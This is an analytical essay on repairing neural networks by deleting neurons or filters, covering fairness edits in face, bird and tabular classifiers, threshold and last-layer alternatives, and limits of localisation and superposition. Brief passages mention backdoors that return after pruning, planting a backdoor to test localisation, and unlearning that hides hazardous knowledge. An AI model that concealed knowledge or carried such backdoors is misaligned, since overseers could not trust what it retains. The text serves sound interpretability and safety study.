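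SqueezeNet did even worse, correctly classifying only 54.7% of the darker-skinned women, whom Ghorbani and Zou call Black women. This was barely better than chance. Its average accuracy on the benchmark was 84.9%. Ghorbani and Zou used half of the portraits to compute each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on the benchmark, deleted the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy rose to 81.9% on Black women and to 91.7% on average. They also report a substantial improvement for white women and a slight loss of accuracy on CelebA.

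Half of the benchmark contains about 135 Black women, so the edited network got about 37 more of them right, too many to be chance. But the portraits used for scoring came from the same six parliaments as the test portraits. Official portraits have similar lighting, poses and expressions, so the improvement might be smaller for Black women in other kinds of photos.

### What happened to the men

Ghorbani and Zou plot accuracy for all four groups, but in the text they give a figure only for Black women. If the average weights the four groups equally, Black women's 27.2-point gain alone raises it by 27.2 / 4 = 6.8 points, exactly the reported increase. The other three groups must then have had no net gain, so any gain for white women was offset by an equal combined loss for Black and white men.

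The groups differ somewhat in size. Buolamwini and Gebru report 21.3% darker-skinned women, 23.3% lighter-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. If the average counts every face equally, Black women account for 0.213 × 27.2 = 5.8 of the 6.8 points, which leaves one point for everyone else. The table shows what this implies for men.

| If white women gained | Men's change, counting faces equally | Men's change, counting groups equally |
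|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +1.8 points | 0 |
| 5 points | −0.3 points | −2.5 points |
| 10 points | −2.4 points | −5 points |
| 15 points | −4.5 points | −7.5 points |

White women's accuracy improved substantially, so men almost certainly lost some. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so white women gained at most 23 points and men lost at most about eight on average.

The experiment measured performance by average accuracy on the benchmark, which Ghorbani and Zou describe as a good measure of fairness. But average accuracy doesn't measure disparity, even on a balanced dataset. A classifier that gets 100% right in three groups and 60% in the fourth averages 90%, so Shapley values based on the average would favour it over one that gets 85% right in every group. In this experiment, the accuracy gap between Black women and the average of the other three groups did shrink, from roughly 40 points to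 roughly 13.

### Waterbirds over land and blond men

Shah and colleagues edited two ResNet-50 networks, one that told waterbirds from landbirds and one that told blond people from everyone else. Both networks did badly on a group that was rare in training. The researchers used COAR scores to choose which filters to edit, comparing examples from the weakest group with examples from the other groups.

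| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest group | Waterbirds over land | Blond men |
| Labelled examples for scoring | 10 from this group, 10 from others | 20 from this group, 20 from others |
| Filters deleted | 210 | 26 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 64% → 83% | 47% → 85% |
| Average of the four groups | No loss | 84% → 90% |
| Overall test accuracy | No loss | Down 5 points from 96% |

Besides the twenty or forty labelled examples, Shah and colleagues needed to know the group of each image in the validation set they used to choose the number of deletions. Someone with only forty labelled images would have to choose that number with much less information.

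On CelebA, the gain for blond men came with a combined loss for the other three groups. The average accuracy over the four groups rose from 84% to 90%, a total gain of 24 points. Blond men gained at least 38, so the other three groups lost at least 14 points between them, give or take rounding. This is consistent with the drop in overall accuracy, since blond men are far too rare to affect it much. Shah and colleagues call the gains in both networks comparable to those of specialised training methods, including robust optimisation and dataset balancing.

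### NeuFair's search for a group of neurons

In *NeuFair*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) searched directly for a group of neurons to delete, without using attribution scores. They used small, fully connected networks, with 48 to 384 hidden neurons, that answer a yes-or-no question about a person from tabular data. For example, one predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and another predicts whether someone will default on a credit card.

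Their measure of unfairness is the equalized odds difference:

EOD = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|).

A group's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its real "yes" cases that the network labels "yes", and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its real "no" cases that the network labels "yes". If the TPR is 70% for men and 50% for women, and the FPR is 20% for men and 10% for women, the EOD is 20 points. Unlike the measure in SHARPEN's Census test, the EOD depends on the correct answers.

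The search uses simulated annealing:

1. Delete a random set of neurons.
2. Pick one neuron at random, and delete it if it is present or restore it if it is missing.
3. Compute the cost of the new set on validation data. The cost is the EOD, plus a penalty of three times the original EOD if the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value.
4. Keep the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
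5. Gradually lower the temperature T, repeat for an hour, and use the best set found.

The fourth step helps the search escape sets that no single change can improve. At T = 0.05, the search accepts a cost increase of 0.02 about 67% of the time, and at T = 0.01 only about 14%.

Dasu and colleagues compared NeuFair with deleting the single best neuron, which they found by trying every one. This single-neuron deletion stands in for DICE, an earlier method that Monjezi, Tan and colleagues designed to locate individual neurons behind discrimination (*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). The table gives the EOD on test data in percentage points, averaged over ten networks for each row.

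| Prediction and groups compared | Original | Best single neuron deleted | NeuFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| Income, by race | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Response to a bank's offer, by age | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 9.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Use of medical benefits, by race | 20.6 | 19.2 | 8.4 |

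NeuFair improved six of the seven averages, in most cases by much more than the best single deletion. This is evidence against a single neuron being responsible. The groups it deleted aren't necessarily small, since the search could delete up to 20–40% of the hidden neurons. The networks may have withstood these deletions unusually well because Dasu and colleagues had trained them with dropout.

Some of the improvement on the validation data did not carry over to the test data. For the bank's offer, the EOD fell to 0.9 points on the validation data but only to 7.3 on the test data. For reoffending by sex, it fell from 2.3 to 0.5 on the validation data but rose slightly on the test data, where five of the ten networks became less fair. Dasu and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting and partly to how fair these networks already were. They also tried a random walk, which accepts every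 change and keeps the best set it has visited. It did better than simulated annealing on three of the seven test averages and only slightly worse on most of the others.

To check the search, they took networks with only 32 hidden neurons and tried all 43,076,484 ways of deleting between four and nine of them, which took 60 hours. Simulated annealing came within 0.08 points of the lowest possible EOD in one hour. In each of the five networks tested, at least 93% of the deletions reduced the F1 score by more than the permitted 2%, and no more than 0.1% came close to the best result. A random deletion of this size would therefore almost always fail as a repair. This comparison with random deletion is far more complete than either image study provides.

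### Moving the threshold instead

A classifier with two answers computes a score and compares it with a threshold, usually zero. Suppose a network answers "woman" if a face's score is above zero and "man" otherwise, and suppose one filter lowers every face's score by 1. Setting that filter's output to zero raises every score by 1. Here is what would happen to 100 invented faces from each group:

| Group | Score above 0 | Score between −1 and 0 | Score below −1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
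|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55 | 27 | 18 | 55% | 82% |
| White women | 88 | 8 | 4 | 88% | 96% |
| Black men | 2 | 4 | 94 | 98% | 94% |
| White men | 1 | 4 | 95 | 99% | 95% |
| Average | | | | 85% | 91.75% |

These averages, and the figures for Black women, are almost the same as in the real experiment. Leaving the network intact and moving the threshold from 0 to −1 gives the same answer for every face as deleting the filter. The filter in this example has nothing to do with race, or even with faces. Black women gain most only because more of them were just below the threshold.

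The real repair may have worked differently. Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation, which would preserve any effect that was the same for every image. The score could still shift if the deleted filters responded more strongly to parliamentary portraits than to the images used to compute the mean, or if later layers produced an unusual score from the mean. Setting weights or outputs to zero, as the other two studies did, can shift the score more directly.

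After any deletion, a face's new score is

new score = old score + c + r,

where c is the average change over a balanced set of faces and r is the rest of the change, which differs from face to face. Moving the threshold can imitate c but not r. A researcher can therefore subtract c from the edited network's scores and test it again. If accuracy on Black women stays near 82%, the deletion has done something that a new threshold could not. If it falls back to about 55%, a new threshold would have been enough. Another option is to compare the networks by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, because this doesn't depend on the threshold at all.

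If a new threshold works as well as deleting neurons, it is the better repair. It changes one number, is easy to reverse, and leaves all the network's information in place. It also takes almost no computation, whereas Shapley values and COAR require running the network many thousands of times.

### Signs of a shift in the published results

COAR's selection rule can easily pick filters that only shift the score by the same amount on every image. Suppose one filter raises the "landbird" score by 0.3 on every image, and another raises it by 0.3 only when the background is land. The table shows how much each filter adds to the correct class's margin in each group, and how much that contribution for waterbirds on land differs from the average for the other three groups.

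| Filter | Waterbirds over land | Waterbirds over water | Landbirds over land | Landbirds over water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every image | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Active over land only | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |

The difference is the same for both filters, so they would rank close together, though their t-statistics would differ slightly because the first filter's weights vary more across the reference images. Deleting the land detector would make the network less dependent on backgrounds, while deleting the other filter would only make it more likely to predict "waterbird".

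Accuracy on landbirds over water would distinguish these effects. These images are also hard for a network that relies on backgrounds, but a shift towards "waterbird" would lower accuracy on them. The repaired network's accuracy on this group must be at least 83%, since that is its accuracy on the worst group. A rise from the original accuracy would be good evidence that the edit reduced the influence of the background, but Shah and colleagues don't give separate figures for this group. The CelebA result looks more like a shift. A network that has become more likely to answer "blond" will recognise more blond men, but it will also mislabel more people with other hair colours, who make up most of CelebA.

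Another experiment on SqueezeNet shows that deletion can strongly bias a network toward one answer. As Ghorbani and Zou kept deleting filters, accuracy on CelebA fell suddenly from 60% to 40%. They explain that the test set is split 60–40 between the two genders. A network that gives the same answer for every face will score either 60% or 40%, so a few more deletions must have switched it from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other. These networks were already badly damaged, and a milder edit would shift the answers less.

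The evidence is more direct for NeuFair. Dasu and colleagues say that their networks predict "no" more often as more neurons are deleted. This raised accuracy in three of the tasks, because the correct prediction is "no" for between 78% and 88% of the people in those datasets. Predicting "no" more often also tends to reduce EOD, their measure of unfairness. A network that predicts "no" for everyone has true and false positive rates of zero in every group, so its EOD is zero too. The limit on the F1 score rules out that extreme but still allows networks to move towards it.

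The size of the shift follows from the figures they report. If e is the share of wrong answers, F is the F1 score and π is the share of real "yes" cases, then

correct "yes" answers = F × e / (2(1 − F)),

all "yes" answers = 2 × (correct "yes" answers) + e − π.

For medical benefits, e was 0.212, F was 0.533 and π was 0.17. The original networks therefore answered "yes" for 28% of all people and did so correctly for 12.1% of all people. The results for the three tasks are approximate because the inputs are averages over ten networks.

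| Task | People given "yes" | Real "yes" cases found | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a bank's offer | 24% → 12% | 82% → 54% | 14.7 → 7.3 |
| Credit card default | 27% → 22% | 59% → 51% | 9.0 → 2.7 |
| Use of medical benefits | 28% → 13% | 71% → 44% | 20.6 → 8.4 |

In the first and third rows, the repaired networks predict the positive class about half as often as before and miss many more of the people who belong to it. If the true and false positive rates had shrunk by the same proportions in both groups, the EOD would have fallen by roughly as much as it did. A higher threshold might well have produced this drop without any deletion.

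A shift explains less of the other results. For credit card default, the positive rates fell by only 13% and 27%, but the EOD fell by 69%. For income by sex, the share of people given "yes" fell by about 1.4 percentage points, while the EOD fell from 11.6 to 7.3. Here the deletions seem to have changed one group's answers more than the other's. But many people in one group may have had scores close to the threshold, as in the invented example, so a direct comparison would be needed to be sure.

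None of these studies made that comparison. Dasu and colleagues discuss an established method that equalises error rates by adjusting a finished classifier's answers according to each person's protected attribute, such as race or sex. They object that it relies on randomness, but they don't test NeuFair against it. *FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that changes only uncertain answers. When a score is close to the threshold, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable answer and members of the other group get the unfavourable one. Both methods treat people differently according to their group, which may be unlawful or require information that isn't available. A single threshold for everyone avoids this problem and would be the fairest comparison for deletion.

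### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Engineers can retrain this layer on a separate set of examples without changing the others. This is more flexible than moving the threshold, which is equivalent to changing only the constant in the sum. Retraining can also have the same effect as deleting a last-layer feature, by reducing its weight to zero, but it can't reproduce the deletion of a filter in an earlier layer, which changes the features themselves.

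The method works if a network has learned the useful features but gives too much weight to misleading ones. For instance, a network that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds might detect both webbed feet and water but rely mostly on the water. Retraining the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group would shift weight towards the feet.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer on separate examples can raise worst-group accuracy even if those examples are unbalanced. They used the same two datasets and type of network as Shah and colleagues, plus two text datasets. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that the network represents unseen images differently from its training images in a way that makes the retrained layer less biased. They then varied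 the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1 in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining helped significantly only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. When it was worse balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy.

The balance of the examples therefore mattered more than the two-stage procedure. Balance may also explain some of the gain from deleting neurons, because Shah and colleagues took half of their scoring examples from the weakest group, which made up a small minority of the training data. If so, many other ways of using the same examples could produce that part of the gain.

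Hill and colleagues did not test deletion, and Shah and colleagues did not report a test of last-layer retraining. Deletion could have an advantage when labels are very scarce. A ResNet-50's last layer has thousands of weights, and training could easily overfit them to 40 images, while deletion only involves choosing whether to keep or remove each filter. But Shah and colleagues also used a labelled validation set, and a fair comparison would also use it for last-layer retraining. Hill and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set for CelebA and a fifth of the training data for Waterbirds.

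### Neurons with more than one use

Deleting the neurons behind a disparity does more harm when the classifier also needs them for correct predictions. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (Shoby, Palmer and Kurian, 2026) gives an example from a network that classifies skin lesions. The ten neurons most active for young women with the disease were even more active for older men with it, and they responded more strongly to older and male patients whether or not those patients were ill. This would explain why the network tended to overdiagnose men and older patients and to miss the disease in women and younger patients. Deleting these neurons would probably remove much of the evidence of disease along with the unwanted signal of age and sex.

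Shoby and colleagues instead retrained the network with a penalty that spreads the evidence for disease more evenly over the neurons in the last layer before the output. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 12.0 to 0.7 points, and the gap between age groups fell from 10.8 to 0.9, while AUC rose slightly. On a smaller set of eye scans, most gaps narrowed, but the gap in false positive rates between men and women grew from 2.2 to 4.8 points, and AUC fell from 84.7 to 81.7. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the penalty made the network worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones on the eye scans.

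Gao and colleagues also kept the neurons they suspected. Their method finds chains of neurons that rely on a protected attribute, identifies the training examples that activate those chains, and retrains the network on those examples with the other neurons switched off. This forces the suspect neurons to rely on the rest of the information about each person. Across three datasets, the method reduced the gap between groups in the rate of favourable answers by 58% on average. Monjezi and colleagues' results with DICE also include an alternative to switching neurons off. In an income network, switching off one neuron reduced the output's dependence on protected attributes such as sex, race and age by 19.6%, and forcing another neuron to stay active reduced it by 17.6%.

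In language models, a deletion can also shift a bias while appearing to remove it. Suppose an attention head raises the probability of "he" relative to "she" after the name of any occupation. Deleting it would bring the model closer to an even balance for engineers, whom it usually calls "he", but further from one for nurses, whom it usually calls "she". A test made up mostly of jobs like engineering would show a large reduction in bias. Dasu and colleagues list unfairness and toxicity in large language models as future work, but they plan to combine dropout with further training.

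### Weak classes

The evidence on weak groups comes from three image networks and seven sets of small networks for tabular data. There is much less evidence on weak classes, such as the ImageNet class on which a ResNet-50 gets only 16% of images right. None of these studies deleted units from a trained network with many classes to raise accuracy on its weakest class. The gender classifier study comes closest, since "woman" was the weaker of the two classes on the parliamentary portraits and accuracy improved for both groups of women.

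Shah and colleagues used deletion to correct individual ImageNet errors. In one case, deleting three filters changed a ResNet-50's prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified validation image this way, with a separate edit for each. The median edit lowered accuracy by at most 0.2%, or up to 100 of the 50,000 validation images, which is a large loss for correcting one image.

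The side effects fell mostly on similar images. After the "ballpoint pen" edit, the images whose margins changed most, in either direction, tended to show pen-like objects. An edit that helped a weak class would probably also affect the classes most often confused with it. The filters that corrected individual errors were mostly in the last few layers, where the network distinguishes fine details.

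For weak classes, too, a simple alternative to deletion is to add a constant to the class's output score, which makes the network choose that class more often. If the network classifies 50 of 100 cat images correctly, and the "cat" score is less than one unit below the top score for another 30, adding one unit to the "cat" score raises accuracy on cats to 80%. The network will also mislabel some dogs and foxes as cats. Anyone claiming that deletion helps a weak class should show that it reduces accuracy on the other classes by less than this method does.

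Sakai and Hotta (2025), in *Long-Tailed Data Classification by Increasing and Decreasing Neurons During Training*, instead removed neurons while training on datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. At set points in training, their method ranks neurons by the size of their loss gradients, giving extra weight to rare classes. It adds neurons where the gradients are largest and removes an equal number where they are smallest, so the network's size stays the same. Like ordinary pruning, it removes the neurons that seem to matter least. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many examples as its smallest, accuracy rose slightly in two of four types of network and fell in the other two.

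## What deletion shows about where a behaviour is located

Deleting neurons can stop a behaviour that comes from somewhere else in the network. Ghorbani and Zou compare a faulty network to a broken-down car, whose owner needs to know whether the engine or a tire is to blame. Removing parts is an unreliable way to find out. For example, disconnecting the battery will silence a faulty car alarm, even though the fault is not in the battery.

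### Four claims about a set of neurons

Someone who says that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Test | What deletion can show |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the neurons changes the behaviour | Delete them and measure the behaviour on new data | Can establish it |
| The neurons are necessary | Delete them and try to bring the behaviour back | Can refute it, and supports it if every attempt fails |
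| The neurons are sufficient | Keep only these neurons working, or copy their outputs into another run | Can test it only by deleting all the other neurons |
| The neurons do nothing else | Delete them and measure every other behaviour | Can refute it, but never fully establish it |

Bau and colleagues' scene classifier comes close to meeting the first three. Deleting the 20 units that mattered most to "ski resort" nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, so this ability depended on them. Deleting all the other units in the layer reduced it only slightly, so the 20 were almost sufficient within that layer, though they still received inputs from all the earlier layers. But deleting the 20 units also made the network worse at recognising other classes, so they were not specific to ski resorts.

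Dixit and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model Mixtral. In one early layer, deleting a single expert lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while deleting the other seven made no significant difference. Yet this expert contributed to all nine of their tasks, which ranged from subtraction to recognising Italian.

Deleting neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that are sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary. If an attack works when either neuron A or neuron B is active, deleting one changes nothing because the other is still enough. Single deletions do find neurons that are necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the attack works only when A and B are both active, deleting either one stops it.

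For the 16 filters in Inception-v3, only the first claim holds. Deleting them stopped the original attack, but they are not necessary for the network's vulnerability, since a fresh attack can still fool the edited network. They also do other work, because clean accuracy fell by seven points. Sufficiency remains untested. Deleting the other 17,200 filters would destroy the network, but there is a gentler test:

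1. Run the network on an attacked image and record the outputs of the 16 filters.
2. Run it on the original image, replacing those filters' outputs with the recorded ones.
3. See whether the network now gives the attacker's label.

The 16 filters are sufficient for the attack to work if copying their outputs from a run on the attacked image into a run on the original image reproduces the attack's effect. The reverse test, which copies their outputs on the original image into a run on the attacked image, would show whether the filters are necessary. It would also be fairer than mean ablation, because the replacement values come from almost the same picture.

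### The case for localisation

The evidence that a few filters matter is nevertheless strong. Ghorbani and Zou stopped nearly all of the original attacks by deleting fewer than one filter in a thousand, and the effect held on images they had not used for scoring. Shah and colleagues' edits generalised further, from computer-generated words to real handwriting and from photographs to sketches.

The filters' scores for adversarial vulnerability and for accuracy have a rank correlation of only 0.3, which also suggests that the two depend on partly different filters. If the same filters mattered for both, there would be little reason to call some of them vulnerable.

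This figure makes the two roles look more separate than they probably are, because the vulnerability score is a filter's contribution to the attack minus its contribution to accuracy. Let r be the correlation between the two contributions, and let k be the spread of the attack contributions divided by the spread of the accuracy contributions. The correlation between the vulnerability score and the accuracy score is then

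(rk − 1) / √(k² + 1 − 2rk).

If the contributions were unrelated (r = 0), the result would be negative. With k = 2, a result of 0.3 requires r to be about 0.72. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, but it suggests that filters which help the attacker tend to help the classifier too. Most filters have scores close to zero, where sampling error largely determines their order, and this noise can hide a strong relationship.

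The deletions are better evidence that the two lists differ, since deleting the top filters for accuracy nearly destroyed the network and deleting the top filters for vulnerability did not. The subtraction also explains some of this difference. Ghorbani and Zou could have separated the two effects by reporting the correlation between the contributions before subtracting.

### Redundancy and compensation

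Two neurons that carry the same information can both look useless when a researcher deletes them one at a time. A neuron can also look useless because another part of the network compensates for it, changing its behaviour only after the deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of compensation its name. Deleting one attention layer of a language model often caused a later layer to make up for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so networks can develop this compensation without having neurons randomly switched off during training.

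They also found late layers that lower the score of whichever answer is leading, which helps explain compensation. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer responds to the high score by subtracting 2. If someone deletes the neuron, the later layer stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 1 instead of 3.

A researcher can measure the direct effect (3) by deleting the neuron while holding all later layers at their original outputs, and the total effect (1) by letting those layers respond. Repairing a classifier requires the total effect, because that is what users will see. A researcher who wants to know where the network computes its answer also needs the direct effect.

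Some compensation comes from the network's design. Transformers rescale the inputs to each layer to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the rest. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet uses stored averages and cannot adjust this way, so compensation may be weaker in the image classifiers that Shah and colleagues edited.

### Shared neurons

Redundancy and compensation make neurons look less important than they are. Neurons shared by many behaviours cause the opposite mistake, because deleting them damages whichever behaviour the researcher measures. In Mixtral, experts in the first six layers made similar contributions to every task that Dixit and colleagues tried. In the later layers, contributions were similar among related tasks, such as addition and multiplication, but differed sharply between arithmetic, languages and geography. A researcher who tested only arithmetic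 could easily mistake an early, general-purpose expert for an arithmetic expert.

Having only a few important neurons therefore does not mean that each one specialises in a single class. In Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers, training with a penalty on large weights made the networks rely on a few neurons, but each of these helped to recognise several digits. The networks with the fewest responsible neurons were also the ones in which a single neuron helped to recognise the most digits.

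### Rival sets

A behaviour has no single location if several different sets of neurons would pass the same test. In Ghorbani and Zou's comparison, deleting the filters chosen by conductance stopped the original attack, as did deleting those chosen by Shapley value. Deleting the conductance filters was the worse repair, but there is as much reason to call them the location of the attack.

There may be thousands of different sets of neurons whose deletion gives nearly the fairest result. In Dasu and colleagues' exhaustive search of 43 million deletions, at most 0.1% came close to the fairest result, but even 0.01% would be more than 4,300 sets. Many of these sets probably overlap, and the neurons that appear in nearly all of them would be better candidates for the source of the unfairness than any one set.

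*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues point out that methods for explaining neural networks, including those based on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and checking whether the data could single out one explanation.

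This suggests three checks for deletion. The first is to apply the whole procedure to an untrained network and see how large an "improvement" it finds. The second is to score the filters separately on two halves of the data and compare the filters selected. Two random sets of 16 filters from Inception-v3 would share 16 × 16 / 17,216 = 0.015 filters on average, so even a handful in common would show that the scores are not just noise. The third is to exclude the chosen filters and search again. If a second set works as well as the first, the behaviour is not located in either set.

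### Deleting directions instead of neurons

When many neurons share a feature, a researcher can delete the feature instead of the neurons. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared the two in a 125-million-parameter language model. Oskin had redesigned some of the model's neurons to compute logical combinations of two signals, such as "A and not B". One neuron in the first layer separated commas and very common words like "the" from content words like "Nintendo". Deleting it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity.

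Oskin then removed the matching direction from the layer's output. If h is the list of numbers that the layer outputs, and u is a list of weights describing the feature, scaled to length one, then

h′ = h − (h · u)u

removes the feature whichever neurons supplied it. Suppose 100 neurons each supply a hundredth of the feature. Deleting one leaves 99% of it, while removing the direction leaves none. In Oskin's model, removing the direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a neuron that marked sentence boundaries, the figure was 228. Oskin concludes that a neuron's activity can be good evidence that the model is using a feature, even when the model doesn't need that neuron, and that deleting single neurons will systematically understate a feature's importance.

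The experiment supports this conclusion, but the figure of 148 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The layer outputs 768 numbers for each word, so a random direction typically captures only about 1/768 of the variation in them. The difference between common words and content words is likely to capture far more. A harder test would compare it with other directions along which the output varies just as much. The damage was also not very specific, since the increase in loss was only 1.6 times as concentrated on common words as elsewhere, compared with a figure of 4.2 for the sentence-boundary direction. These directions clearly affect the model's predictions, but probably in more ways than their labels suggest.

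Oskin's deletions of larger groups also show redundancy. Deleting the redesigned neurons from one layer at a time raised the loss by about 3.5 nats, summed over all the layers. Deleting them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16 nats. Much of that increase was general damage, because deleting the same number of ordinary neurons at random raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

Directions do not always locate a behaviour better than single neurons do. In the scene classifier with the waterfall detector, deleting single units did damage that was more concentrated in particular classes than deleting random mixtures of units did. That network's units therefore matched its classes better than arbitrary directions did. The advantage of directions depends on finding the right one, as Yang and colleagues did for backdoors.

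### Locating a fact and editing it

Knowing where a behaviour is located may not help someone change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers identified by one method of locating facts in language models did not predict where an edit to the fact would work best. The method scrambles the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, for example when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It then restores the original activity in one layer at a time to see where this brings the answer back.

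A successful edit doesn't show where the original information was stored. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An edit that makes layer 10 add 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, although layer 10 played no part in recalling the fact. The same applies to deletion, because the value that replaces a deleted neuron's output can also push the network towards a new answer.

Shah and colleagues call the question contested. They counter Hase and colleagues with evidence that some methods can find information whose location researchers already know, and that localisation has helped improve the calibration of language models, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy. They argue that their own results support the same side, because deleting the components they identified using COAR's scores changed the network's behaviour as intended.

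Hase and colleagues located facts with one kind of intervention and edited them with another, whereas COAR uses deletion for both, so this reply doesn't refute them. COAR's success supports a weaker but useful claim, that measuring the effects of deletions is a good way to choose a deletion. Shah and colleagues say they aim to predict how deletions change a network's output, rather than to trace a human-defined behaviour to particular components. Those predictions stay fairly accurate when the size of the deletion changes. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of deleted filters rose from 10%, the share used for scoring, to 15%.

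Experiments that plant information in a known location are a better model for future tests. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted information in a small set of a language model's weights and checked whether localization methods could find it. The methods showed promise, but even the successful ones picked out neurons that were not specific to one memorised passage. Someone could run the same test on an image classifier by allowing only 25 chosen filters to change while the network learns a backdoor, then checking whether COAR ranks those filters highest.

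Even a lasting change in behaviour may leave the underlying information in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods used further training instead of deletion, but the backdoors that return after pruning show that deletion can also leave information behind.

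### More features than neurons

Deleting a neuron is most selective when the neuron represents only one feature and no other neuron represents that feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks often represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once.

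The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Each feature produces a pair of neuron outputs, and the three pairs point 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures a feature by how far the outputs point in that feature's direction, and a full reading is 1.

| Feature | Outputs of neurons 1 and 2 | Reading after deleting neuron 1 | Reading after deleting neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
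| Y | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Z | −0.5, −0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Deleting neuron 1 eliminates X and weakens Y and Z. Deleting neuron 2 leaves X intact but makes Y and Z indistinguishable, because both now produce the outputs −0.5 and 0. Neither deletion removes one feature without affecting the others. Removing X's direction instead doesn't help, because that direction is the same as neuron 1.

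A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons' outputs equally, and the other raises the first neuron's output and lowers the second's by the same amount. Deleting either neuron damages both features. But the features' directions are at right angles, so removing one direction eliminates one feature and leaves the other untouched. If the directions overlapped, removing one would also damage the other feature.

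### How mixed neurons really are

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier and forerunner of the network that Ghorbani and Zou edited. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped establish the standard interpretation of such neurons but withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had mistaken ordinary generalisation for superposition. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

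Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things, which superposition would predict they do.

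Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak a response has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

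Two other papers from 2026 support part of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with its neurons as with features extracted by a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

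A neuron with one output can still have several uses. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its output is easy to interpret, but deleting it to weaken one fact could weaken the other. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Being able to interpret the neurons therefore doesn't mean that the fact is located in only a few of them.

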